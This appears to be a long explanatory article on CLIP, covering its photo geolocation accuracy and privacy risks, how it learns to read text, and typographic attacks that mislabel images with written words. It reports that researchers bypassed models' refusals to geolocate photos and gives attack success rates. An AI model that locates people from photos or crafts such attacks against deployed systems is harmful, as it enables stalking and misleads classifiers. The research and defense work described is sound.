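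The second test used IM2GPS, a set of 237 photographs with known coordinates. For each one, the researchers searched a million other photographs for the one with the most similar embedding and used its coordinates as the guess. This placed 13.9 percent of the photographs within 1 km of the right spot, 32.9 percent within 25 km and 62.0 percent within 750 km. PlaNet, which Google had trained specifically for this task in 2016, scored 8.4, 24.5 and 53.6 percent. CLIP outscored it without such training, but newer specialized systems did better than CLIP. The test set was small, and famous landmarks were overrepresented in it.

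### Models built on CLIP

In 2023, researchers adapted CLIP for geolocation in three main ways. The simplest was to continue its training with captions about places. Haas, Alberti and Skreta did this in *Learning Generalized Zero-Shot Learners for Open-Domain Image Geolocalization* (2023). They collected 1.1 million Google Street View images and generated a caption for each that named the nearest town, the region and the country. Their model, StreetCLIP, first predicts the most likely country and then the most likely of that country's 30 largest cities.

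GeoCLIP replaces captions with coordinates. Vivanco Cepeda, Nayak and Shah (2023), in *GeoCLIP*, kept CLIP's image encoder fixed, added two small layers to it, and trained a new encoder that turns a latitude and longitude into an embedding. They used 4.72 million Flickr photographs with known locations and a contrastive loss like CLIP's. To locate a photograph $I$, GeoCLIP compares it with a large list of coordinates $g$ and picks the best match:

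$$\hat{g}(I)=\arg\max_{g}\; V(I)\cdot L(g)$$

Here $V$ is the image encoder and $L$ is the location encoder. Coordinates barely change from one street to the next, so a simple network has trouble telling nearby places apart. GeoCLIP passes the coordinates through sine and cosine functions of different frequencies. Low frequencies help distinguish large regions, and high frequencies help distinguish streets. GeoCLIP placed 1.1 percent of test photographs within 1 km of their true location using only the lowest range of frequencies, 13.6 percent using only the highest, and 14.1 percent using all three ranges.

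Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023), in *PIGEON*, divided the world into cells based partly on administrative borders and trained a model to choose the right cell. Ordinary classification would treat a guess in the next cell as no better than one on another continent. To avoid this, they gave every cell a target value that falls with distance:

$$y_i=\exp\left(-\frac{d(g_i,x)-d(g_*,x)}{75}\right)$$

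Here $x$ is the true location, $g_i$ is the centre of cell $i$, $g_*$ is the centre of the right cell, and $d$ is the distance in kilometers. The right cell has a target of 1. If its centre is 20 km from the true location, a cell whose centre is 50 km from that location gets 0.67, and one 500 km away gets 0.002. PIGEON also continues CLIP's training with generated captions, which mention details such as the climate and which side of the road people drive on. After choosing some likely cells, it compares the picture with training images from those cells to refine its guess.

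PIGEON takes in four Street View images that together show a place's full surroundings. On 5,000 new locations, its median error was 44.4 km, and it identified the right country 92.0 percent of the time. It also won all six games against a leading professional at GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess the location of Street View scenes. A simpler version, with one image and a plain CLIP encoder, had a median error of 148 km. The largest single improvement came from using four images instead of one, which cut the error from 131.1 to 60.8 km. The 44.4 km result is therefore less informative about accuracy on ordinary photographs, which usually show only one view.

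Haas, Skreta and colleagues trained a second model, PIGEOTTO, for single photographs, mostly from Flickr. The table shows the percentage of photographs in IM2GPS3k, a set of about 3,000 Flickr photographs, that each model placed within a given distance of their true location.

| Model | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km | 2,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | – | 19.5 | 34.0 | 60.0 | 78.1 |
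| StreetCLIP | – | 22.4 | 37.4 | 61.3 | 80.4 |
| GeoCLIP | 14.1 | 34.5 | 50.7 | 69.7 | 83.8 |
| PIGEOTTO | 11.3 | 36.7 | 53.8 | 72.4 | 85.3 |

CLIP placed 60 percent of the photographs within 750 km without extra training. The gap at 25 km is larger partly because the first two models can only predict the centres of large cities.

The street-level results probably depend a lot on places that appear in the training data. Haas and colleagues found that in IM2GPS3k and three similar test sets, 58 to 77 percent of the locations were within 100 meters of a photograph in the Flickr training set. In a harder set of Street View images, only 8 percent were. On that set, GeoCLIP placed 0.6 percent of images within 1 km of their true location and 3.1 percent within 25 km, while PIGEOTTO placed 0.7 and 9.2 percent.

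*Towards Interpretable Geo-localization* (2025) describes a later model that also matches images with coordinates but is meant to be easier to interpret. The paper reports better accuracy than GeoCLIP at every distance, but its GeoCLIP figures are identical to those Vivanco Cepeda and colleagues reported for a version trained on 5 percent of the data. The full version of GeoCLIP was slightly more accurate than the new model.

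### How accurately current models locate photographs

General-purpose vision-language models can now locate photographs without special training. *Learning to Wander* (2026) found that GeoCLIP identified the general area well but was less accurate than the leading general-purpose models at the city and street levels. Gemini-2.5-Pro had the lowest distance error, 134 km.

*GeoAgent* (2026) tested models that could move around a location before guessing where it was. Gemini 3.0 Flash had a median error of 5 km and named the right city 50.1 percent of the time, compared with 996 km and 7.1 percent for the human reference group. Results differed greatly between models. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, had a median error of 688 km.

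The median doesn't show how large some of the mistakes were. Gemini's average error in the same test was more than 900 km, because a few guesses on the wrong continent can outweigh many that are nearly right. *ERGeoBench* (2026) found a large gap between average and median errors in every model it tested. It also found that even models good at identifying the country did much worse when their guesses had to be within 1 km.

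General-purpose models have less of an advantage on the older IM2GPS3k test. According to *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 placed 37.8 percent of photographs within 25 km, about the same as PIGEOTTO in 2023, and 62.2 percent within 750 km, ten points lower than PIGEOTTO. Gemini 3.0 Flash placed only 20.7 percent within 25 km and 29.2 percent within 2,000 km. Since most of its guesses were either close or extremely far off, it may often have failed to give a usable answer. Differences in instructions and tools can matter as much as differences between models.

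Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report the results most relevant to privacy in *Not Where You Think*. They collected 525 ordinary outdoor photographs from around the world and removed any with famous landmarks or other direct signs of the location. They then had each model list visual clues and use them to narrow down the location step by step.

| Model | Within 1 km | Within 25 km |
|---|---|---|
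| Gemini-3-Flash | 25.7% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 17.0% | 48.4% |

Broad features of a scene mostly helped identify the general area, while exact guesses depended more on small, distinctive details. About 60 percent of the photographs came from two older public collections, so the models may have seen some of them in training. But both models are smaller and cheaper, and stronger ones might do better.

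### The privacy risk

Someone who wants to find out where a person lives or spends time no longer needs to know much about geography. In the test by Shi and colleagues, locating a photograph cost about 17 cents with Gemini-3-Flash and 12 cents with GPT-5-mini. At those prices, a stalker could check 500 of someone's photographs for less than $90.

The risk is greater when a stalker has several photographs from the same area. If a model places a quarter of photographs within 1 km of their true location and its errors are independent, at least one of ten guesses will be that close about 95 percent of the time. In practice the errors will be related, and the stalker won't know which guess is right, but several guesses close together would be a strong hint. Knowing the city also helps. GeoCLIP's accuracy within 1 km rose from 14.1 to 26.2 percent when its options were limited to coordinates within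 25 km of the right place.

The danger of being located from a photograph predates these models. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of a man who used selfies a Japanese pop idol had posted to work out where she lived, then went there and assaulted her. Current models let many more people make this kind of inference.

Companies can train their models to refuse requests to locate a photograph, but Wang and colleagues got around the refusals every time with carefully written prompts. Developers can also keep a model private, as Haas, Skreta and colleagues did by not releasing PIGEON's weights because of the potential for misuse. They argue that military uses deserve particular scrutiny. (The US Army helped fund GeoCLIP.) Withholding one specialized model offers little protection, though, when general-purpose models with similar abilities are available to anyone.

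People can instead alter a photograph before they post it. Shi and colleagues developed a method that finds the most revealing details and replaces them with ones that fit a different place. The share of photographs that Gemini-3-Flash located to within 1 km fell from 25.7 to 3.8 percent. However, the altered photograph no longer shows exactly what was there.

Wang and colleagues alter photographs, in ways meant to be invisible, until GeoCLIP can no longer locate them properly. They use GeoCLIP as a substitute for commercial models, which they can't see inside. The same changes reduced the accuracy of five commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to below 5 percent, counting a guess as correct if it fell within 1 km. This suggests that these models rely on some of the same visual cues as GeoCLIP, which is built on CLIP.

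### The missing San Francisco neuron

The researchers at OpenAI ran their own photographs through CLIP and noticed that it could often recognize San Francisco, and sometimes even a neighbourhood such as Twin Peaks. They searched for a San Francisco neuron but didn't find one. They also used attribution to see which neurons contributed to the match, and found that San Francisco didn't break down neatly into concepts such as "California" and "city". They concluded that the information must be stored in a less obvious way, perhaps as a direction or a more complex shape in the space of activations.

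A direction is a weighted sum of many neurons, and in zero-shot classification the caption's embedding supplies one. If CLIP reliably matches photographs of San Francisco with the city's name, then a direction in the embedding space must separate them from photographs that match other names. Attention pooling may make the relationship more complicated for the neurons one step before the embedding. The main puzzle is therefore why the direction doesn't reduce to a few neurons that people can interpret.

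The evidence may be spread thinly over many neurons. Suppose 200 neurons each have an average activation that is 0.2 standard deviations higher for photographs of San Francisco than for photographs of other cities. In a set with equal numbers of both kinds of photograph, a single neuron would classify only about 54 percent correctly. If the neurons vary independently, the average of their sum differs between the two kinds by $0.2\times\sqrt{200}\approx 2.8$ standard deviations, enough to classify about 92 percent correctly. Real neurons aren't independent, so the gain would be smaller. None of the 200 would look like a San Francisco neuron to someone examining its top images.

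The number of region neurons is a poor measure of how well CLIP can distinguish places. RN50x4 has only three neurons for Africa, but it may still distinguish individual African countries through combinations of neurons, just as it recognizes many people who have no neuron of their own. CLIP might likewise keep much of its ability to recognize San Francisco if the West Coast neuron were switched off.

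GeoCLIP provides further evidence that CLIP holds detailed information about places. It uses the output of a fixed CLIP encoder to predict where a photograph was taken, choosing among 100,000 coordinates, far too many for CLIP to have a neuron for each. The comparison is indirect because GeoCLIP uses ViT-L/14 rather than RN50x4, and its added layers were trained on millions of photographs with known locations.

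OpenAI's observation about San Francisco is anecdotal, and OpenAI did not report how often CLIP was right. Lee, Park and colleagues measured a similar ability in *What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?* (2026), using Street View images from eight parts of Greater Los Angeles, including Hollywood, Koreatown and Santa Monica. Zero-shot CLIP named the right area for 39.0 percent of the images, compared with 12.5 percent for random guessing. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's unchanged features did no better, at 38.5 percent. When the researchers also trained the image encoder, accuracy rose to between 76 and 82 percent. However, the model may partly have memorized locations, because more than half of the test images came from exactly the same coordinates as a training image.

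Lee and colleagues also replaced the names of the areas with descriptions of their buildings, plants and streets. Zero-shot accuracy stayed almost the same, at 36.2 percent, but fell to 11.2 percent when they assigned the descriptions to the wrong areas. CLIP can thus distinguish these areas about as well from descriptions of general features as from their names, as expected if it recognizes a neighbourhood by combining many ordinary visual cues. The experiment doesn't show which cues matter most or which neurons represent them.

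## How CLIP learns to read words in images

CLIP learned to read words in images without being trained specifically to do so. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, its developers noticed early on that it was starting to recognize words, and it improved steadily throughout the project. The most likely cause is that many of the web images in its training data contain words that also appear in their captions, so an image encoder that recognizes those words can match more images to the right text.

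### Why reading lowers the loss

Suppose a batch contains three plain book covers that show only a title, and each caption gives the title. An encoder that registers only "book cover" gives the three captions equal probabilities, so its loss is log 3 = 1.10. Now suppose the encoder recognizes just enough of each title to raise the similarity of the right caption by 0.02. If the factor $\alpha$ is at its cap of 100, the right caption's probability becomes

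$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+1+1}=\frac{7.39}{9.39}=0.79$$

and the loss falls to 0.24. The encoder doesn't need to know what the titles mean. It only has to produce an embedding for the letters "garden" that lies close to the text encoder's embedding for captions containing "garden".

### Text in the training data

OpenAI hasn't published CLIP's training data, so researchers have mostly studied LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned images from the web. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023), Lin, He and colleagues used software to find and transcribe the text in all the images in the collection. They found text in 54.6 percent of the images, and in a third of all images at least one of the words was also in the caption. On average, 15 percent of a caption's words appeared in the image, or 30 percent if they allowed for small transcription errors.

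Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, sorted 500 LAION pairs by hand according to what connects the image to its caption:

| What matches the caption | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Visual content only, no text in the image | 46.7% |
| Text only, as on many book covers | 20.7% |
| Both text and visual content | 19.1% |
| Visual content, with unrelated text in the image | 9.8% |
| Nothing | 3.7% |

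If CLIP's own training data had the same mix, a batch of 32,768 pairs would include nearly 6,800 that the model could match only by reading.

But LAION probably overstates how common such pairs are. Its creators kept only pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored as good matches, and CLIP gives high scores to images whose text repeats the caption. Lin and colleagues also checked CC12M, a smaller collection built without CLIP. About 37 percent of its images contained text, and only 6 percent of caption words appeared exactly in the image. In *Less is More*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found text in about 40 percent of the 1.1 billion images they used at Apple. Text in images is therefore common with or without CLIP's filtering, but the filtering may favor pairs whose captions repeat that text.

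To see how much OpenAI's CLIP relies on this text, Lin and colleagues painted over it. The average similarity between the images and their captions fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting over areas where other images had text lowered it only to 0.326, so most of the drop came from losing the words. With $\alpha$ at 100, the difference of 0.029 between the two painted versions divides the odds of choosing the right caption over a given wrong one by about 17, if the wrong caption's similarity stays the same.

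### Training without the text

Lin and colleagues trained small CLIP models from scratch on different selections of 12 million LAION pairs. A ResNet-50 model trained on a random selection reached 36.0 percent zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. Training only on images without text raised this to 40.9 percent, and training only on images with text lowered it to 12.9 percent.

Text in an image does little harm to accuracy if the caption doesn't repeat it. In a smaller experiment with three million pairs, every image contained text. The model reached 19.3 percent accuracy when no caption shared a word with its image, close to the 20.4 percent for a random selection. When every word of every caption appeared in the image, accuracy fell to 1.2 percent. Captions in the last set also tended to be shorter, which may account for some of the drop.

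Among small models that differed only in their training data, those trained on images with text were the best at matching pictures of words to the same words typed. Lin and colleagues also trained a larger model on 107 million image-caption pairs, after removing every image in which their software had found text. The average similarity between a picture of a word and the word itself was 0.16 for this model, compared with 0.32 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.37 for a model trained on LAION-2B. Similarities from different models aren't strictly comparable, and Lin and colleagues' model had much less training data than the other two. But the small models showed the same pattern, which is good evidence that CLIP learns to read from captions that repeat text in the images.

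The high figure for the LAION-2B model also suggests a feedback loop in which one CLIP model learns to read and favors images with matching text, and a second model trained on those images reads even more readily.

Image-caption pairs that a model can match by reading alone waste training time when developers mainly want it to recognize objects. Cao and colleagues trained models for the same number of steps on different versions of their data. Removing all images with text raised ImageNet accuracy from 68.7 to 70.8 percent, even though it left only about 700 million pairs. Blurring the text while keeping every pair gave 68.3 percent. The improvement therefore seems to come from dropping pairs that teach the model little about how things look, not just from hiding the words.

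Maini and colleagues cover the text in each image, measure how well the rest matches the caption, and discard the half of the pairs with the lowest scores. In a pool of 64 million pairs, this raised a ResNet-50 model's ImageNet accuracy from 26.3 to 32.5 percent. Removing every image whose text overlapped with its caption gave only 29.1 percent, because it also removed useful pictures, such as a wine bottle with "vintage" on the label. In a separate experiment, adding images that matched their captions only through text did about as much harm as adding mislabeled ones.

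Reading is still useful for some tasks. Lin and colleagues trained another image-and-text model, BLIP, on three million pairs and tested how often it ranked the right image first for a caption when the images contained text. It succeeded 70 percent of the time after training only on images with text, 56 percent after training on a random selection, and 32 percent after training on images without text.

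### How well CLIP reads and when it learns to

CLIP reads some kinds of text much better than others. OpenAI reported that zero-shot CLIP recognized 90.0 percent of single words cropped from photographs, but only 51.0 percent of house numbers from street photographs. On handwritten digits it scored 88.4 percent, worse than a simple classifier trained directly on the pixels. Blurry images and repeated digits caused some of the errors on house numbers. Training on captions probably also did less to teach CLIP to read numbers, since a caption is more likely to repeat the title on a poster than the number on a door.

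Park, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, studied when CLIP models learn to read text in images. They made 3,000 images, each showing a full written caption, and tested how often the models picked the matching typed caption at different points in training. The models improved at recognizing objects from the start, but could barely read until they had processed about 200 million image–text pairs, after which their reading improved abruptly. Among 114 publicly available models, reading appeared only in those with a zero-shot ImageNet accuracy of about 40 percent or more.

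Park and colleagues suggest that contrastive training favors the general content of a picture first. This makes sense because, early in training, telling a book from a dog rules out far more wrong captions than telling one book title from another. But this order alone doesn't show that a model must recognize objects to learn to read.

### Letters or meanings

An image encoder could match a picture of the word "playground" to the typed word without connecting either to swings and slides. In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) tested for that connection without the text encoder. They made a picture of each category's name, encoded these pictures and ordinary photographs with a ViT-B/32 model's image encoder, and matched each photograph to the most similar picture of a name.

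| Photographs | Names as pictures | Names as typed text | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 (365 kinds of scene) | 15.58% | 37.25% | 0.27% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 10.58% | 56.72% | 0.1% |

CLIP did much worse than it did with typed names but far better than chance, so its image encoder must connect some written words with what they describe.

Materzyńska and colleagues also tested whether CLIP can read strings that aren't words. They generated 20,000 nonsense strings of three to eight random letters, made a picture of each, and had CLIP match each picture to a string from the full list. It was right 61.77 percent of the time, where chance is one in 20,000, compared with 76.38 percent for 20,000 real words. CLIP had almost certainly never seen most of the nonsense strings, so it must be able to recognize letters and their order without relying on meaning.

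The lower score for nonsense may have causes other than the missing meaning. There are only 17,576 possible three-letter strings. If all lengths were equally common, about 3,300 of the strings on the list had three letters, and each differed by a single letter from about a dozen others. Real words are usually easier to tell apart, and CLIP's text encoder was also trained on them far more than on nonsense strings.

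Park and colleagues found a similar gap between letters and meaning. Their models matched more than 70 percent of the pictures of captions to the typed captions, but only about 10 percent to the photographs that the captions described. That is still about 300 times better than chance, and a larger model reached about 20 percent. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the typed caption has exactly the same words as the picture, while several photographs might fit the same caption.

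The gap likely exists because training compares images with texts but never with other images. A photograph of a playground and an image of the written word "playground" can both be close to the caption "playground" without being close to each other. If each has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the caption and they have nothing else in common, their similarity to each other is only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. *CLIPPO* (2022) describes a model that avoids this problem by turning captions into images and using a single encoder for both captions and photographs, so that training compares photographs with written words directly.

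*Language-biased image classification* (Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues, 2022) used a test from psychology to look for a shared representation of words and pictures. When people name the category of a picture with a word printed over it, a wrong word slows them down more if its meaning is close to that of the picture. Psychologists usually explain this by assuming that written words and pictures activate the same concepts.

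Lemesle and colleagues printed 150 words, some for broad categories such as "animal" and others for specific ones, on each of 274 pictures. They then checked whether each word changed CLIP's classification of the resulting 41,100 images. The printed word often changed the answer, a weakness that attackers can exploit. Even when the word wasn't among the possible answers, it changed the classification of 28 to 41 percent of images. Some of the new answers were related to the printed word, so CLIP can connect a word in an image with a different typed word of similar meaning. Words close in meaning to the picture were no more likely to change the answer than unrelated words, and similar spelling made no difference either.

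Lemesle and colleagues also measured how much the embeddings of 156 pictures differed from one another, before and after adding the same word to every picture. If the word "animal" and a picture of an animal had the same representation, adding the word should have affected animal pictures differently from the rest. Instead, the embeddings of all the pictures became more alike, and the pattern of differences between categories stayed much the same whether the word was "animal" or "person". The results were similar for six CLIP image encoders, including RN50x4. They conclude that CLIP represents written words separately from pictures.

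CLIP's representations of written words and photographs must overlap somewhat, because photographs match pictures of words far above chance. Adding one word to every picture shifts all their embeddings in a similar way, which could hide a small overlap. The findings are consistent with mostly separate representations that have a weak connection between them. Multimodal neurons such as the Spider-Man neuron could provide some of that connection, while many other neurons respond only to lettering or only to visual content.

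### Word embeddings made from pictures

Written words can also have meaningful relationships with one another inside the image encoder. Goh and colleagues examined these with the same method that gave the nearest neighbors of "xbox":

$$e(w)=V(w)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{w'}V(w')$$

Here $V(w)$ is the list of activations for a picture of the word $w$, and the average is over $n$ = 10,000 English words. The result, $e(w)$, is an image-based word embedding.

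The subtraction is necessary because all the pictures show black letters on a white background. Suppose three neurons have activations of (10, 1, 0) for one word and (10, 0, 1) for another, and the first neuron responds to the black-on-white lettering. The cosine similarity is about 0.99, although the words have nothing else in common. If the average over all words is close to (10, 0, 0), subtracting it leaves roughly (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which have a similarity near 0. Goh and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.98 for one real pair before the subtraction, and say that all the values were inflated in this way.

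They compared the nearest neighbors of a few words with those from an older model trained only on text. These are some of the words on each list:

| Word | Model trained on text | CLIP's image encoder |
|---|---|---|
| France | Austria, Belgium, Germany, Italy | French, Francis, Paris, Les, Des |
| Jesus | God, Sati, Christ, Satan | Christ, God, Bible, Gods |

The text model's neighbors for "France" are other countries, which could replace it in a sentence. CLIP's neighbors are mostly words that a picture from France might contain, including common French words such as "les" and "des". This fits Goh and colleagues' view of CLIP's neurons as features for topics. The list for "France" also includes "Pairs", which is "Paris" with two letters swapped, so spelling matters too.

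Subtracting "Man" from the embedding of "King" and adding "Woman" can lead to "Queen", but Goh and colleagues got such results only in some cases, and only after leaving out neurons that respond to spelling. None of this requires a connection to photographs. CLIP could place "France" near "Paris" because captions often contain both words, even if it had never linked either to the Eiffel Tower.

### Neurons for letters

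The neurons that Goh and colleagues left out belong to a small family they call typographic neurons, which includes the "-ing" neuron described earlier. That neuron responds to text in different sizes and to rotated text, so it doesn't depend on one exact arrangement of pixels.

Goh and colleagues were surprised to find typographic neurons, which respond to common letter combinations, in the last convolutional layer, where other neurons already respond to the meanings of words. They suspect that typographic neurons help CLIP represent text it can't fully read, much as a child spells out an unfamiliar word. Nonsense strings seem like an ideal test case, but nobody has tested whether CLIP gets worse at reading them with these neurons switched off. There also seem to be too few of these neurons to distinguish 20,000 random strings. Much of the spelling information is probably spread across neurons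 that appear to respond to other subjects, as is the information that lets CLIP recognize San Francisco.

### Other languages and scripts

OpenAI filtered CLIP's training data to keep English text, but the model learned some words from other languages. Goh and colleagues found a "positivity" neuron that responds to images of the written words "Thank You", the French "Merci", the German "Danke" and the Spanish "Gracias". It also responds to words of congratulation, including the Indonesian "Selamat".

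Goh and colleagues suggested two possible reasons why CLIP learned some of these words but, as far as they could tell, none in other scripts. The filter may have let through more text in Latin-alphabet languages, or a model that has already learned the alphabet may need fewer examples to learn another language that uses it.

Later tests confirm that CLIP reads other languages less well than English. Xiao, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *MIEB*, turned pairs of sentences into pictures and compared the similarity of their embeddings with people's ratings of how close the sentences were in meaning. Perfect agreement would score 100. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 64.5 for English, but only 35.1 for tests that used other languages or compared sentences in two languages. Even the English score may not reflect meaning alone, since sentences with similar meanings often share words, which an encoder could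 match by their letters. The lower score is an average over different scripts, so it doesn't show how much worse CLIP is at reading those outside the Latin alphabet.

*Centurio* (2025) shows the difference between scripts more clearly, though it tests vision-language models that answer questions about images, not CLIP itself. Without special training in reading, these models could read text in English and other Latin-script languages, but did little better than chance with other scripts. Training them on artificial images of text helped, especially when the researchers also trained the image encoder. A large gap between Latin and other scripts remained even when non-Latin scripts made up a bigger share of the training examples.

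An image encoder can learn to read other scripts much better with enough suitable data. In *On the Design Fundamentals of Pixel Text Representation Learning*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained one on pictures of text in many languages. With carefully chosen pairs of related texts, it scored 53.8 when comparing sentences across languages and 61.8 on the multilingual tests. Training first on pictures of Wikipedia articles raised these scores to 57.2 and 65.3. The encoder came from an existing vision-language model, so it may already have known some of the scripts. Still, the results suggest that CLIP's trouble with other scripts comes largely from its training data rather than from a basic limit of image encoders.

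## Typographic attacks

Because CLIP reads words in images, someone can change how it classifies an object by writing on it, which OpenAI calls a typographic attack. Goh and colleagues put false labels on several everyday items, which often changed CLIP's classification. In the best-known example, CLIP classified an apple as an iPod after they attached a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it.

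### How dollar signs turn a dog into a piggy bank

Some attacks use text that doesn't name the target. One of OpenAI's examples relies on unit 1330, the finance neuron, which responds to piggy banks and also to the string "\$\$\$". The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker writes "\$\$\$" over a photograph of a dog.
2. The finance neuron responds to the dollar signs, although the picture contains no piggy bank.
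3. The neuron has a positive weight for "piggy bank" in the classifier, so the score for that label rises.
4. If the score rises above those of all the dog breeds, the label changes.

In a made-up example, the "Chihuahua" score equals the activation of a dog neuron, and the "piggy bank" score equals the activation of the finance neuron.

| | Dog neuron | Finance neuron | "Chihuahua" score | "Piggy bank" score |
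|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a dog | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Same photo with "\$\$\$" | 7 | 10 | 7 | 10 |

With only these two labels, "piggy bank" gets a probability of 95 percent. The dog neuron is almost as active as before, but the classifier has to choose one label, and neither describes a dog with dollar signs on it. Goh and colleagues show a similar change in a real photograph of a Chihuahua. Without text, "Chihuahua" was the most likely class at 17.5 percent. With the word "pizza" written over the picture eight times, "pizza" got 83.7 percent and "Chihuahua" 1.5 percent.

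The researchers came up with an attack by studying the finance neuron that nobody would find in a list of class names, which is good evidence that the neuron contributes to the error. But they don't report switching the neuron off while leaving the text in place, so it isn't clear how much of the effect depends on it. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) provide a more direct test for transformer versions of CLIP in *Dyslexify*. They found that a few attention heads carry information about written words to the class token, and that changing how much these heads attend to the image patches made attacks stronger or weaker.

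### Success rates in 2021

To measure how often attacks succeed, Goh and colleagues automated them. They added text to 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, using the same font and the same eight positions in each image, then classified the images with RN50x4. They counted an attack as successful if the target class became the most likely one, excluding images that the model had already assigned to that class before the text was added. Without added text, the model classified 74.2 percent of the images correctly.

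"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" found attack words in two ways. One was to look for neurons that respond to particular text, such as a neuron for waste containers that also responds to "trash", "waste" and "garbage". The other was to search ImageNet's class names for short ones that worked as attacks, such as "pizza", "rifle" and "shark".

| Text | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
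|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| "\$\$\$" | Piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

These four rates are for a linear probe, not for zero-shot classification. Goh and colleagues also mention a best-case rate of 97 percent, with about 7 percent of the pixels changed, but don't say which word or which kind of classifier produced it.

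The words that more or less name their target worked better than those only associated with it, but four examples are too few to establish a rule. The rates also don't show how well an arbitrary word would work, because the researchers chose words that seemed promising, and even then the dollar signs failed nearly two-thirds of the time.

Goh and colleagues compare these attacks with adversarial patches, which are stickers with a pattern designed to make a network misclassify whatever they are attached to, for example as a toaster. They consider their best success rates competitive with those of patches, though the two sets of results come from different models. Typographic attacks are much easier to carry out because they require only pen and paper and no access to the model. But they work only on models that respond to written words, and people can see the text, whereas many other attacks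 change an image in ways that people don't notice.

### The Stroop effect

People also have trouble ignoring written words. In the Stroop test, they have to name the ink color of a word that spells a different color, such as "red" printed in blue. They answer more slowly and make more mistakes than when the word and the ink match. Goh and colleagues gave CLIP similar images and found a very high error rate. They point out that CLIP, unlike a person, can't take longer over a harder image.

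Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, ran a much larger version of the test with 11 color names. On a white background, CLIP chose the written color for 81.1 percent of the images and the color of the letters for only 16.7 percent. They then used 495,000 images in which the word, the letters and the background all indicated different colors, and tried several phrases:

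| Phrase | Written color | Background color | Letter color |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The word is written in X font" | 59.5% | 38.0% | 2.4% |
| "The color of the background is X" | 59.6% | 38.6% | 1.7% |
| "The text says X" | 85.2% | 14.0% | 0.8% |

The first two phrases ask about different parts of the picture, yet they produced almost the same answers. The way CLIP compares images with text helps explain this. The image encoder produces its embedding $u$ without access to the phrase. If the embedding of each phrase is roughly the sum of a part $q$ for the wording and a part $v_c$ for the color $c$, then

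$$u\cdot(q+v_c)=u\cdot q+u\cdot v_c$$

The term $u\cdot q$ is the same for every color, so in this sum the wording can't affect which color scores highest. Real phrase embeddings aren't exact sums, and the third phrase did change the results. Even so, putting a question into the phrase doesn't direct the image encoder's attention to the right part of the picture.

CLIP can detect the color of letters, but a readable color word usually outweighs it. To test whether the low scores for letter color arose because letters cover too little of the image, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, scrambled the letters of each color word while keeping the font, size, position and ink the same. CLIP then chose the ink color about 78 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for real color words that conflicted with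 the ink. With conflicting words, SigLIP-2, a newer model that also matches images with text, chose the ink color only 5 to 6 percent of the time.

The resemblance to people is limited, since related words don't mislead CLIP more than unrelated ones do, as Lemesle and colleagues found.

Arias and colleagues also looked for neurons that might help CLIP connect a color with its name. They found some that respond to the same color whether it appears as a written word, in the letters or in the background. Each picture in the main test set used a different color for each of the three, so a neuron that prefers red in all three cases must respond to each separately. These multimodal color neurons appeared in shallower layers than the multimodal neurons in earlier studies, perhaps because color is a simpler property than a person's identity. Text-selective neurons outnumbered them and were especially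 common in the deepest layers. Arias and colleagues suggest that this imbalance may contribute to the Stroop errors, but they didn't test this by changing the neurons' activations.

### How many models are vulnerable

Typographic attacks affect many more models than the ones OpenAI studied in 2021. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested 99 models that match images with text. They took 1,162 photographs of objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock next to the word "taxi". For comparison, they made a copy of each photograph with the writing covered in the note's color. Each model had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note.

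The handwritten words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points, and digital text lowered it by 36 points. The accuracy of RN50x4, the model with the finance neuron, fell from 98.2 to 32.9 percent. The model had two options, so it chose the written word about two times in three, compared with half the time for random guessing.

SCAM is a demanding test because the attack word is always one of the options. Lemesle and colleagues found that when the list of labels included the word printed on the picture, the word changed CLIP's answer for 93 percent of images with broad categories and 74 percent with specific ones, compared with 28 to 41 percent when the list left it out. An attacker who doesn't know which labels a system uses would therefore probably succeed less often than in SCAM.

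In another respect, the average of 26 points understates the problem. It includes 13 models that had processed at most 128 million training examples, and the handwriting changed their accuracy by less than two points. Park and colleagues' findings suggest that these models hadn't trained long enough to read the notes. Without these 13, the average drop would be about 30 points.

### What makes an encoder vulnerable

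Training data seems to matter a great deal. These are the SCAM results for ViT-B/16 models trained on different collections:

| Training data | Accuracy with handwritten words |
|---|---|
| CommonPool, filtered by caption text | 91.8% |
| CommonPool, unfiltered | 88.7% |
| CommonPool, filtered with OpenAI's CLIP | 71.2% |
| LAION-2B | 69.2% |
| OpenAI's own data | 39.7% |

The three CommonPool models make the best comparison because they drew on the same pool of images and processed the same number of examples in training. Using OpenAI's CLIP to select the data lowered accuracy under attack by more than 17 points. This drop is consistent with the feedback loop described earlier, in which one CLIP model selects training data for the next. The other two models trained for much longer, so the data alone may not explain their lower scores.

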